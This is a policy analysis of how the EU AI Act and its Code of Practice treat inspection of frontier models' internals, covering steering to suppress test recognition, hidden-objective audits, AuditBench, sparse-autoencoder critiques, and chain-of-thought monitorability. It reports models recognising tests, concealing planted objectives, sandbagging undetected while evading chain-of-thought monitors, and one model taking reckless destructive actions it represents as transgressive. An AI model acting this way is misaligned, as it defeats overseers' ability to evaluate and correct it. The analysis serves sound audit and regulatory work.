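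Anthropic has repeated such checks with later models, and the effects have been modest. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, suppression led to somewhat more cooperation with harmful instructions and had little effect on other evaluations, according to passages the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He adds that steering was more reliable at stopping the model from mentioning tests than from recognising them. If so, a clean result may mean only that the model has stopped mentioning the test. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 also describes the behavioural effects of test recognition as modest so far.

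These checks can also distinguish a mistake from a knowing breach of the rules. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, which also covers Mythos 5, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Analyses of the model's internals indicated that it represents these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. A developer would need a different remedy for this than for a model that misunderstood its instructions.

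All of these results come from a single company studying its own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on an open model, so outsiders can check that the technique runs. Outsiders cannot repeat the blackmail experiment on Claude without access to its activations.

### Searching for planted objectives

In the test-recognition experiments, nobody knew the right answer in advance. To measure whether an audit finds hidden problems, researchers need a model whose problem they planted. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers during training, such as a supposed preference for recipes containing chocolate, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective. The fourth,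 which could only query the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

Four teams are too few to prove much, and the unsuccessful team lacked two things, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to an AI investigator, which can repeat the search many times without remembering the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, the investigator succeeded in 13 per cent of its runs, and in 42 per cent when the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to its success. The researchers had used this puzzle while developing the investigator, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

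In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open model. After they trained it to resist questioning, automated interrogation almost never made it reveal its objective. Two indirect techniques also failed, although one had exposed relevant information in 11.4 per cent of attempts on the original model. But one sparse autoencoder feature became active when the model exploited a flaw, whether it was recommending films or adding needless decimal points. The feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers did not know whether finding it would have led an auditor to the objective.

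The Jacobian lens gave a clearer signal on the original model. Its top 25 words included "reward" and "bias" even for a question as neutral as 17 times 23, and neither word appeared for a comparison model without the objective. However, the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who did not might well overlook them in a list dominated by ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

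The largest comparison of auditing tools is less favourable to methods that use internals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty or a tendency to argue against AI regulation. An AI investigator audited every version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. After each audit it could make up to ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any was right.

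With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in about 37 per cent of audits. The best tools raised this to more than 50 per cent without using the model's internals. They generated many varied prompts, for example by making the model write the user's side of a conversation, and so exposed behaviour that direct questions would not. Tools that read activations gave mixed results. The best of them, an "activation oracle" that answers questions about a model's activations in plain language, outperformed conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours in one group of models. It raised the success rate for detecting a tendency to oppose AI regulation from 0 to 88 per cent. Sparse autoencoders helped less often.

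Part of the problem was how the investigator used its tools. Some tools reliably produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but the investigator used them only a few times, followed false leads or drew the wrong conclusion. A skilled human might do better. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports substantial improvements on some AuditBench models with another method that uses internals. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the altered model's and isolates the strongest pattern in the difference.

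AuditBench is still good evidence that inspecting a model's internals cannot replace behavioural tests. It is weaker evidence on whether inspection helps when a model recognises that it is being tested, because most of the planted behaviours did not depend on such recognition. It also used a much less capable model than those Article 55 now covers.

### The case against sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind researchers had been among the main developers of sparse autoencoders, so their doubts about the technique in 2025 are hard to dismiss. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the interpretability team tested whether it helped to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that had not appeared in training. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also needed much less computation. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders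 a lower priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on a wider range of tasks. Probes built on sparse autoencoders did worse on average than ordinary statistical methods. They seemed at first to help with other jobs, such as spotting poor-quality data, but simpler methods did those about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that promising results had repeatedly misled them, and that the advantage disappeared each time they looked hard for a strong method to compare against.

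These studies mostly tested tasks in which the researchers already knew what they wanted to find. Probes suit such tasks, but sparse autoencoders might still be useful for finding things nobody thought to look for. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on that use as well. In a test on artificial data built from a known set of features, the technique recovered only 9 per cent of them. Real activations may differ from artificial data, but a method that misses most features cannot support the claim that a model has no hidden aims.

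This criticism applies less to the experiments on test recognition. Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to pick some of the directions, but it then tested each one by steering, and the directions taken from pairs of sentences also changed the model's behaviour. A misleading label would matter less here, because the evidence is the change in behaviour and the comparison with random directions.

### Reading the chain of thought

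The Code mentions both inspecting a model's internals and reading its chain of thought. An auditor who reads the chain of thought is studying the model's output rather than its internals. That text is much easier to read than activations and often more informative. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly wrote that it was in a test, which readers could see without special tools.

The difficulty is that a readable chain of thought can be unfaithful, leaving out the factor that decided the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought in 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and the rates could be quite different for a harder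 task that a model has to work through in many written steps.

Developers have no general way to correct for this. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it lacked good methods for deciding when and how much to trust a monitor that reads a model's reasoning.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a reader of its chain of thought was less able to detect misbehaviour. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there. The news site Forkast reports that the measure of this control rose from 16.1 per cent for Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's system card as finding significantly lower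 monitorability at most output lengths.

When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. The developer whose model scored thirty on the virus questions may therefore be no more able to detect sandbagging from the model's written reasoning than from its score.

OpenAI's findings have limits. They come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it reports that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and suggests that the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Even so, it concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that go beyond its chain of thought. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*,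 several OpenAI researchers co-authored a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

### What a regulator could reasonably demand

The check for test recognition is the strongest candidate for a requirement. A regulator could ask a developer to report how often its model recognises that it is being tested, repeat its main safety tests with that recognition suppressed, and include a control with random directions. The results would be rates of misbehaviour, which an official can understand without knowing about features. Anthropic has already run a version of this check on several models, so it is feasible for at least one company. The Jacobian lens might reduce the computation needed, since it reads an activation with a single matrix multiplication per layer.

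It would be premature to set a pass mark. Anthropic chose the strength of its steering by hand for each experiment and wrote that more systematic methods were needed. A developer that had to keep misbehaviour below 5 per cent could meet the limit by steering more gently. A regulator could instead require the developer to report results for a range of strengths, up to the point where the model stops producing coherent answers.

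Linear probes are also dependable enough to require for particular purposes. If a developer relies on a probe to detect requests for help with biological weapons, a regulator can ask for its error rates on labelled examples not used to build it. Testing a probe that detects deception is harder, because nobody has a large set of confirmed real cases of a model deceiving its developers. Planted examples are the best substitute, but they have the weaknesses already seen in AuditBench.

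A regulator should not demand proof that a model has no hidden aims, because none of these methods can provide it. The Jacobian lens shows only concepts that correspond to single words or word fragments, and its developers warn that it might miss a well-practised misbehaviour. A finding gives the developer good reason to investigate further, but an inspection that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Legislators should also avoid writing a particular technique into law. A rule drafted in 2024 might well have named sparse autoencoders, and by 2025 one of the leading teams had moved away from them.

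A requirement could also undermine the evidence it relies on. If developers have to show that a model's activations are free of warning signs, they have an incentive to train the model until those signs disappear, whether or not its behaviour improves. Anthropic's July 2026 paper shows that training can change what the Jacobian lens reveals, although the model's behaviour also improved in that experiment. As a safeguard, outside auditors could use tests that the developer has not seen.

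Anthropic recommends that audits using model internals become a standard part of safety testing before release. It has an obvious interest in such a requirement, because it already employs the researchers and owns the tools, so complying would cost it less than it would cost its competitors. The recommendation is still sensible for the largest developers, which can afford the work and whose models are the most likely to recognise when they are being tested.

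### Why auditors need more than inputs and outputs

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats the ability to query a model as the minimum an auditor needs, partly because it carries fewer risks than deeper access. It leaves open when auditors should have more. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that querying is not enough, because auditors who can use a model's weights and activations can mount stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and retrain it to see what abilities emerge. Information about how the developer built and tested the model also helps auditors decide what to look for.

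The later experiments support this argument more specifically. Suppressing a model's recognition of tests requires access to its activations. Comparing weights before and after training requires the earlier version of the model, which perhaps only the developer has. The AI investigator that looked for the planted objective relied on searching the training data. Even the best outside methods in AuditBench needed more than an ordinary chat window, because they made the model continue raw text or write the user's part of the conversation. Auditors need the full text of a chain of thought to judge it, but many companies show users only a summary.

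Developers reasonably worry about security, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards. A developer can avoid handing over a copy by letting the auditor run experiments on the developer's computers, choose which directions to suppress and see every result, including the ones the developer would have left out of its system card. This takes staff time and requires the developer to give up some confidentiality, and the auditor still has to trust that the model on those computers is the one the developer will release.

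## What the Act and the Code require for the most capable models

No article of the AI Act requires the developer of a very capable model to inspect the model's internals, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand the access an inspection would need, including to the model's weights. The Code of Practice requires its signatories to guard against deception during tests, but mostly lets them decide whether to look inside the model to do so.

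### What providers must document

Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models, whether or not the model carries systemic risk. The text in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers to disclose different information to different recipients.

| Recipient | What the provider must supply |
|---|---|
| The AI Office and national authorities | On request, technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, with at least the contents in Annex XI |
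| Companies that plan to build AI systems on the model | Information on its capabilities and limitations, with at least the contents in Annex XII |
| The public | A summary of the content used for training |

Companies that build on a model learn very little about its internals. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires the provider to tell them the model's architecture (the overall design of the network) and its number of parameters, which are mostly weights. It does not require the provider to disclose the values of the weights or explain what they represent. For the phone company's scoring formula, this would be like stating only that it has two steps and four fixed numbers.

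A software company that builds a credit-scoring tool on a laboratory's model might argue that the laboratory must give it more information. Article 53 requires the documentation to enable such companies to comply with their own duties under the Act, and the software company must help the bank interpret the tool's scores. The laboratory could therefore have to disclose, for instance, that its model often misreads tables of figures. The software company is unlikely to obtain the model's weights this way, because the same article protects trade secrets and a laboratory can usually describe a model's limitations from tests alone.

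The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from both kinds of documentation if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Anyone can then inspect the internals, but no one is required to. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

For the most capable models, a second section of Annex XI requires further documentation. The Code's transparency chapter, in the European Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), refers signatories to Measure 10.1 of the safety and security chapter for these requirements. Under that measure, in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, signatories must document the model's architecture in detail, how other software integrates the model, the evaluations and their results, and the safety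 mitigations, and must give this documentation to the AI Office on request. From a description of the architecture, an official could see how the layers connect, but not what the model has learned.

Article 55, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack. Authorities must keep any information they obtain under Articles 53 and 55 confidential.

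The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Interpretability methods fit this requirement poorly. Anthropic's experiments on test recognition are among the more advanced ways of checking a safety evaluation, but they follow no standard protocol, and the company set the steering strength by hand. A set of questions about viruses is easy to standardise, but a model that recognises tests can defeat it. A provider can therefore defend not examining a model's internals on the grounds that the methods are not standardised, while the AI Office could reply that a standardised test the model recognises does not reflect the state of the art. The article does not settle which is right.

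### The Commission's power to examine a model

Under Article 92 of the Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a body of member state representatives. It can do so to check compliance when the information it has gathered is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

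For this purpose the Commission can request access through an API, an interface that lets software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. It can also request access through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. Article 92 does not mention weights, which leaves the same doubt as Article 74 does for high-risk systems.

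The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July 2026, clarifies that access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". Access may cover every level that the provider gives its own employees.

The regulation does not define "system state". Activations are the obvious candidate, because a model computes them during an interaction. Steering changes activations, so on that reading the Commission's experts could suppress a model's recognition of tests and rerun the developer's safety evaluations, as Anthropic did with its own models. No clause of the Code refers to changing a model's internal state while it runs.

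A provider would probably struggle to argue that the implementing regulation gives the Commission more power than the article it implements, because access to weights fits easily within "further appropriate technical means". It could more plausibly dispute a particular request, because the access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. If the Commission only wanted to know whether a model answers questions about explosives, for example, it would have trouble justifying a demand for the weights.

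The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as this is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. Evaluators could then look for signs of deception without revealing those signs to the provider, so the provider could not train the model to hide them.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this work. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. This could shorten the list of candidates, because much of the expertise in studying model internals belongs to people who work at or with the laboratories. A recent contract does not automatically exclude an expert, however.

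Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model but does not require it to. A developer can release a model without any official having examined its activations, so routine checks depend on the developer. For developers that have signed the Code, it determines much of what those checks involve.

### How far the Code's wording binds signatories

The Code's clauses bind signatories to different degrees. Signatories commit to whatever follows the words "Signatories will", but where a clause continues with examples, they may choose other means. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves room for judgement, though less than in everyday English, because the glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk.

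The glossary defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate risk. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. A technique can therefore be state of the art before most companies have adopted it.

Signatories also recognise that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. They agree to read the whole chapter in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Under both principles, the Code's requirements can become stricter as techniques improve, without any change to its text.

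The word "interpretability" does not appear in the safety and security chapter. "Explainability" and "activations" each appear once, in appendices. The chapter refers to chains of thought seven times.

### Testing a model that may be holding back

Measure 3.2 requires signatories to conduct "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations". The evaluations must assess what the model can do, what it tends to do, and what effects it has. They must also include open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody predicted.

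The measure gives these examples of evaluation methods:

- sets of questions and answers, benchmarks and task-based tests
- red-teaming and other adversarial testing
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people to do something dangerous
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it
- simulations, and stand-in tests for classified material

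None of these methods requires evaluators to read a model's internals. Model organisms come closest, because researchers use them to test whether inspection can detect a planted flaw, as in the auditing experiments on hidden objectives. The duty to evaluate is binding, but the list is illustrative, so a signatory can include or omit a study of activations.

The Code requires evaluations to be appropriate for the model and the risk. If a model recognises most tests, question sets alone may not be appropriate for finding out how it behaves in real use. This is a good argument for requiring more than ordinary behavioural tests, but a weaker one for requiring interpretability in particular, since a developer might make its tests more realistic instead.

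Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of "model deception during model evaluations (e.g. sandbagging)". The glossary's definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. The techniques listed in the appendix are examples rather than requirements, and include giving the model more computing time or better tools, adjusting the prompts, and fine-tuning (training the model further).

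Suppose, for example, that the developer of the model that got 30 of 100 virus questions right has decided that a score of 60 would make it too dangerous to release. The developer subtracts a safety margin of 15 points to allow for tests that don't bring out everything the model can do, so a score of 45 or more would stop the release. The model's score is well below that. But if the model is withholding answers and could really score 80, the margin is far too small.

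The developer could fine-tune a copy of the model on a few other virus questions. If the copy then scored 80, the developer would have good reason to think that the model already had the knowledge, because so little training could hardly have taught it the subject. The developer would have learned this from the model's answers alone. If the score stayed at 30, the model might lack the knowledge, or the fine-tuning might have failed to bring it out.

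Suppressing the model's recognition of tests would be another way to check. Appendix 3.2 may require this, depending on whether the technique counts as state of the art and reduces the risk of deception beyond what fine-tuning already achieves. Under the glossary's definition, a technique at the forefront of research counts as state of the art even if only one company uses it, which strengthens the case for requiring it.

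The evidence that the technique achieves more than fine-tuning is weaker, because Anthropic's experiments tested for misconduct, not for concealed knowledge about viruses. The Code also calls for proportionality and allows other means that achieve equal or better safety. A signatory that had never considered the technique would struggle to answer the AI Office's questions about deception, but one that had tried it and found fine-tuning more effective would have a good answer.

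### What "inner workings" means in the Code

Appendix 3.1 requires signatories to conduct evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour". The glossary breaks this down into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are accurate in the test setting, and external validity means they are a fair guide to behaviour outside it.

The chapter refers to a model's "inner workings" only in the glossary entry for internal validity. Among many ways to demonstrate internal validity, the entry lists techniques that increase transparency, such as reasoning traces that represent the model's "inner workings" and that evaluators can read. The phrase is in quotation marks and part of an example, so it creates no obligation.

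The example also concerns the chain of thought rather than activations. A reasoning trace helps establish validity only if it is faithful, and in Anthropic's experiment with hints, the traces often were not. A signatory that relies on this example should therefore show that its model's written reasoning reflects what produced the answers. It could run a similar experiment or compare the text with the model's activations, though the Code prescribes neither.

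External validity may be the more useful standard for interpretability. The glossary suggests documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. When a model behaves well because it recognises the test, the test clearly has low external validity. A developer that measures how often this happens would have evidence about external validity, which the Code requires. It could collect part of that evidence by reading the model's chain of thought, but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

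### Access to activations and gradients

Appendix 3.4 contains the chapter's most direct reference to model internals. Signatories must give their evaluation teams "adequate access to the model", including, as appropriate, its activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought. Gradients measure how a small change in a model's internal values would change its output. Logits are the raw scores a model gives every possible next word before it picks one. The teams must also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, such as one that does not refuse dangerous requests.

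The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary, and "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires. Read with these definitions, the clause makes access to activations part of adequate access whenever the evaluation needs it. The words "as appropriate" would not let a signatory refuse simply because it preferred to keep activations private.

Two things weaken the clause. The signatory makes the first judgement about what its evaluation needs, and a team that runs only question sets does not need activations. The appendix also guarantees access without requiring anyone to use it, so a company could let its evaluators read every activation in a model and still release the model after only conventional behavioural tests.

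Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model and give them adequate access, information and time under the same standard. Samwald and colleagues say that twenty business days is appropriate for an evaluation in most cases. A signatory can do without independent evaluators if it looks for them early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

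A signatory can also avoid outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model it already knows. The new model must score no higher than the reference on suitable benchmarks, apart from small differences that do not materially increase the risk. The two models must also have no known differences in characteristics such as propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways) that could materially increase the risk.

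To use this exemption, the signatory must have sufficient visibility into the reference model's characteristics, including its propensities. Appendix 2.1 assumes such visibility for every model that the signatory developed itself. This assumption is doubtful, because the auditing experiments suggest that developers can have all of a model's weights and still miss what it is inclined to do. A developer that has never looked for a hidden tendency also does not know of any difference. The Code calls for a wide safety margin to account for missing information, which reduces the problem but does not solve it.

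Wider access also increases the danger of theft. Most of the chapter's provisions on weights protect them, for example through encryption, a register of every copy and limits on how many people have direct access. Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to consider this danger when they give evaluators deeper access, and to take appropriate security measures. That wording favours supervised access on the developer's own computers over refusal, but a cautious company could cite security as a reason to offer less access than an evaluator wants.

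### Rules on the chain of thought

Most of the Code's references to looking beyond a model's final answer concern the chain of thought. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a released model and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, with chains of thought for both if available. The similarly-safe exemption applies here too.

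This commitment is binding, and it is valuable because many companies show ordinary users only a summary of the reasoning. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But Measure 3.5 does not mention activations, so an outside evaluator may receive activations for a test before release but only the text of the reasoning afterward.

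Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to monitor their released models and to take into account a list of example methods. One of these methods is to monitor aspects of a model that outsiders cannot see, "e.g. hidden chains-of-thought". A signatory must consider this method but can decide to rely on others.

Measure 5.1 requires appropriate safety mitigations that withstand attempts to defeat them, and lists examples. The eighth covers "other emerging safety mitigations", such as methods for achieving transparency into a model's reasoning or for stopping it from subverting its other safeguards. A signatory does not have to use any method on the list, and "emerging" suggests the drafters did not think such methods were ready to be required. Interpretability tools could fit here, for example a probe that monitors a model's activations for signs of deception, although the Code mentions only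 the reasoning text.

The same list includes filtering out training data that might lead to undesirable tendencies "such as unfaithful chain-of-thought traces". This is also only an example, but it implies that signatories should care whether a model's reasoning reflects what it is doing, as well as whether people can read it.

Before release, each signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report that describes the model and its risks and justifies the decision to proceed. Under Measure 7.5, the report must include the information the AI Office needs to understand material changes in the risk landscape. Point 3 gives the example of a model whose reasoning has become harder for people to read, which can weaken safeguards that depend on reading it.

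OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, and this measure should capture that kind of change. The example about legibility does not quite fit, because Astra's reasoning could be readable and still leave out incriminating information. The general duty still applies, because a monitor that reads the reasoning becomes a weaker safeguard whether the text is illegible or incomplete. A signatory that reported only whether the text was legible would be reading the measure too narrowly.

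### Explainability as a source of risk

Appendix 1.3.3 of the Code lists "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" among the potential sources of systemic risk. Signatories must use this appendix as a basis when they analyse the sources of a possible risk to decide whether it is systemic. They therefore have to consider whether a poor understanding of their model makes the risk worse, but the appendix does not commit them to improving that understanding.

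Article 55 is probably best read as requiring a provider to take its limited understanding of a model into account, for example by setting a larger safety margin or tighter restrictions on use. The text might support a stronger reading, because it requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks "including their sources". If lack of explainability is a source, a provider arguably has to reduce it. But the same appendix also lists a model's ability to use tools and its number of users, and Article 55 presumably does not require providers to take away a model's tools or turn customers away in every case, since a provider can mitigate a risk without removing each of its sources.

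The appendix also lists capabilities relevant to hidden behaviour, including a model's ability to reason about itself, to detect whether it is being evaluated and to evade human oversight. Like the entry on explainability, these entries specify what signatories should look for but not how to look for it.

### Loss of control and the other specified risks

Appendix 1.4 lists four risks that every signatory must treat as systemic, regardless of its own analysis of the model. They are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each risk, the signatory must develop scenarios, evaluate the model and estimate the probability and severity of harm.

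Loss of control is the risk in the Code most closely linked to safety interpretability. The appendix defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include deception by the model and resistance to changes in its goals. Behavioural tests are least reliable for a model that hides such tendencies, so evidence from its internals would be most valuable in these cases. Signatories must assess the risk, but they may choose which evidence to use within the general standard for evaluations.

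The rules for deciding whether the risk is acceptable give hidden aims less weight. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory must define measurable tiers for each specified risk, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It must base these tiers on the model's capabilities and may also use its propensities. For example, a company could define its highest tier for loss of control by whether a model can copy itself to another server without help.

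The Code's focus on capabilities makes sense for weaker models, because a model that cannot copy itself to another server will not do so, whatever its aims. But once a model reaches the tier, the developer has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model would not misuse the ability. A hidden aim would undermine both arguments. The focus on capabilities therefore only postpones the need for interpretability, and it may not do so for long given what current models can do.

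Discrimination is not among the four specified risks. Signatories must consider non-discrimination as an example when they list possible systemic risks, and the appendix on sources of risk includes "discriminatory bias". But a signatory can conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, and it then need not analyse it further under this chapter. Someone who suspects that a bank's scoring tool treated her unfairly has to rely on the GDPR, discrimination law and the AI Act's high-risk rules.

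### What the AI Office learns about the evidence

The Model Report lets the AI Office check many of the choices that the Code leaves to signatories. Under Measure 7.3, signatories must describe in the report the access that internal and external evaluators received. The AI Office can therefore see whether evaluators had access to the model's activations or only to a chat interface, and can ask why.

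The report must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples let officials judge a test for themselves. The Code does not require equivalent evidence about a model's internals, so the AI Office might receive a table of results from a steering experiment without the data needed to check it. The Office could ask for more under Article 92.

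Signatories must also describe the limitations of their safety mitigations. The Code's example is that training a model on instances of bad behaviour can make future instances harder to identify. A similar worry is that developers might train a model until the warning signs in its activations disappear. A signatory that had done this would have to disclose it if the training made a safeguard less effective.

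Signatories must update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification for releasing the model. Measure 7.6 gives the example of developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods". If a new way of detecting sandbagging cast real doubt on the original tests, it could therefore oblige a company to reconsider a model already on sale. For their most capable models, signatories must in any case send an updated report at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

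The public receives much less. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary of the report only if and insofar as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A company could state in its summary that it studied its model's internals and leave out the results.

### From the drafts to the final text

Experts wrote three drafts of the Code between November 2024 and March 2025. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) announced the first on 14 November 2024.

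*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) followed in December and set out 21 commitments, 19 of which applied only to models with systemic risk. Under the commitments were measures, and under the measures were key performance indicators meant to show whether a company had carried them out. The drafters wanted both measures and indicators to be specific, but they called the indicators preliminary and expected the final version to be more detailed, especially in its indicators.

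The final text's safety and security chapter has ten commitments and no performance indicators. This matters for model internals because an indicator could have made a general duty precise. For example, the drafters could have measured compliance with the duty to prevent deception by whether a company had rerun its main tests while suppressing the model's recognition that it was being tested. Instead, the chapter uses terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art", whose meaning depends on the signatory's judgement and the AI Office's view of it.

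The final chapter has fewer commitments than the second draft, but the requirements did not all become weaker. The second draft had separate commitments on external risk assessment and whistleblower protection. Independent evaluation is now in an appendix, but it still binds signatories unless an exception applies. Whistleblower protection became weaker in form, because the final chapter mentions informing staff about whistleblower policies and not retaliating against them as examples of a healthy risk culture. Other EU law still protects whistleblowers.

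The Code remained open to new methods throughout drafting. The second draft said that finding the best ways to understand and ensure the safety of these models "remains an evolving challenge", and the final recitals repeat that phrase. Both texts encourage providers to advance the state of the art and offer recognition to companies that achieve equal or better safety by other means.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* refined the commitments and measures again while keeping the Code's objectives. Detailed indicators for model internals would have been risky in early 2025 because they could easily have required the wrong technique. Google DeepMind's researchers were then losing confidence in sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic had not yet published its experiments on suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested. Because the Code left such indicators out,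 signatories and the AI Office must now work out, model by model, when evaluators need to examine a model's internals.

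## One recruitment tool under both sets of duties

Suppose that in 2028 a software firm sells a tool that reads CVs and recommends whom to interview. The firm built the tool on a laboratory's frontier model, which it accesses through an API. An employer uses the tool to fill IT jobs. In its instructions, the employer describes the company's culture and tells the tool to pick only the best tenth of applicants. The tool recommends rejecting Daniel, a network technician. A recruiter agrees, and the employer turns him down.

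The model carries systemic risk, so the laboratory has duties under Articles 53 and 55. The laboratory has also signed the Code. The tool is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment. The firm launched it after December 2027, when the high-risk rules begin to apply. The firm processes CVs only on the employer's behalf, so the employer is the controller under the GDPR.

### What each company must disclose

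| Who | To whom | When | What |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | AI Office | Before release | Model Report on systemic risks |
| Laboratory | AI Office and national authorities | On request | Technical documentation, including test results |
| Laboratory | Software firm | When the firm plans to build on the model | The model's capabilities and limitations |
| Software firm | National authorities | On request, once the tool is on sale | Technical documentation of the tool |
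| Software firm | Employer | With the tool | Instructions for use, including accuracy and known risks |
| Employer | Workers and their representatives | Before using the tool | Notice that it will use the tool |
| Employer | Applicants | When it uses the tool on them | Notice that they are subject to the tool |
| Employer | Daniel | On request, after the refusal | The tool's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86) |

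Under the GDPR, Daniel can also ask for the logic behind the recommendation if the recruiter drew strongly on it. Recruiters may rely on such recommendations more often than they think. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened CVs with a racially biased simulated AI. Even when the bias was only moderate, they followed the AI's recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time. If the employer's records show a similar rate, Daniel could argue that the tool made the decision and that the employer owes him an account of the procedure and principles actually applied.

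### What the software firm learns about the model

Information is first lost between the laboratory and the software firm. The minimum information that the laboratory must give the firm under Annex XII, as the European Commission reproduces it, covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, licence, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. It does not include test results, which go into the documentation for the authorities. An official can therefore learn how the model performed in the laboratory's evaluations, but the firm that sells a hiring tool based on the model might not.

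Like the maker of the credit-scoring tool, the firm can argue that Article 53(1)(b) entitles it to whatever information it needs to comply with the Act, even beyond the minimum. Providers of high-risk systems must check their data for bias, so a laboratory that knows its model treats applicants differently depending on their names would have trouble justifying not telling the firm. But the laboratory may not know, because bias can depend on the employer's instructions, which it has never seen.

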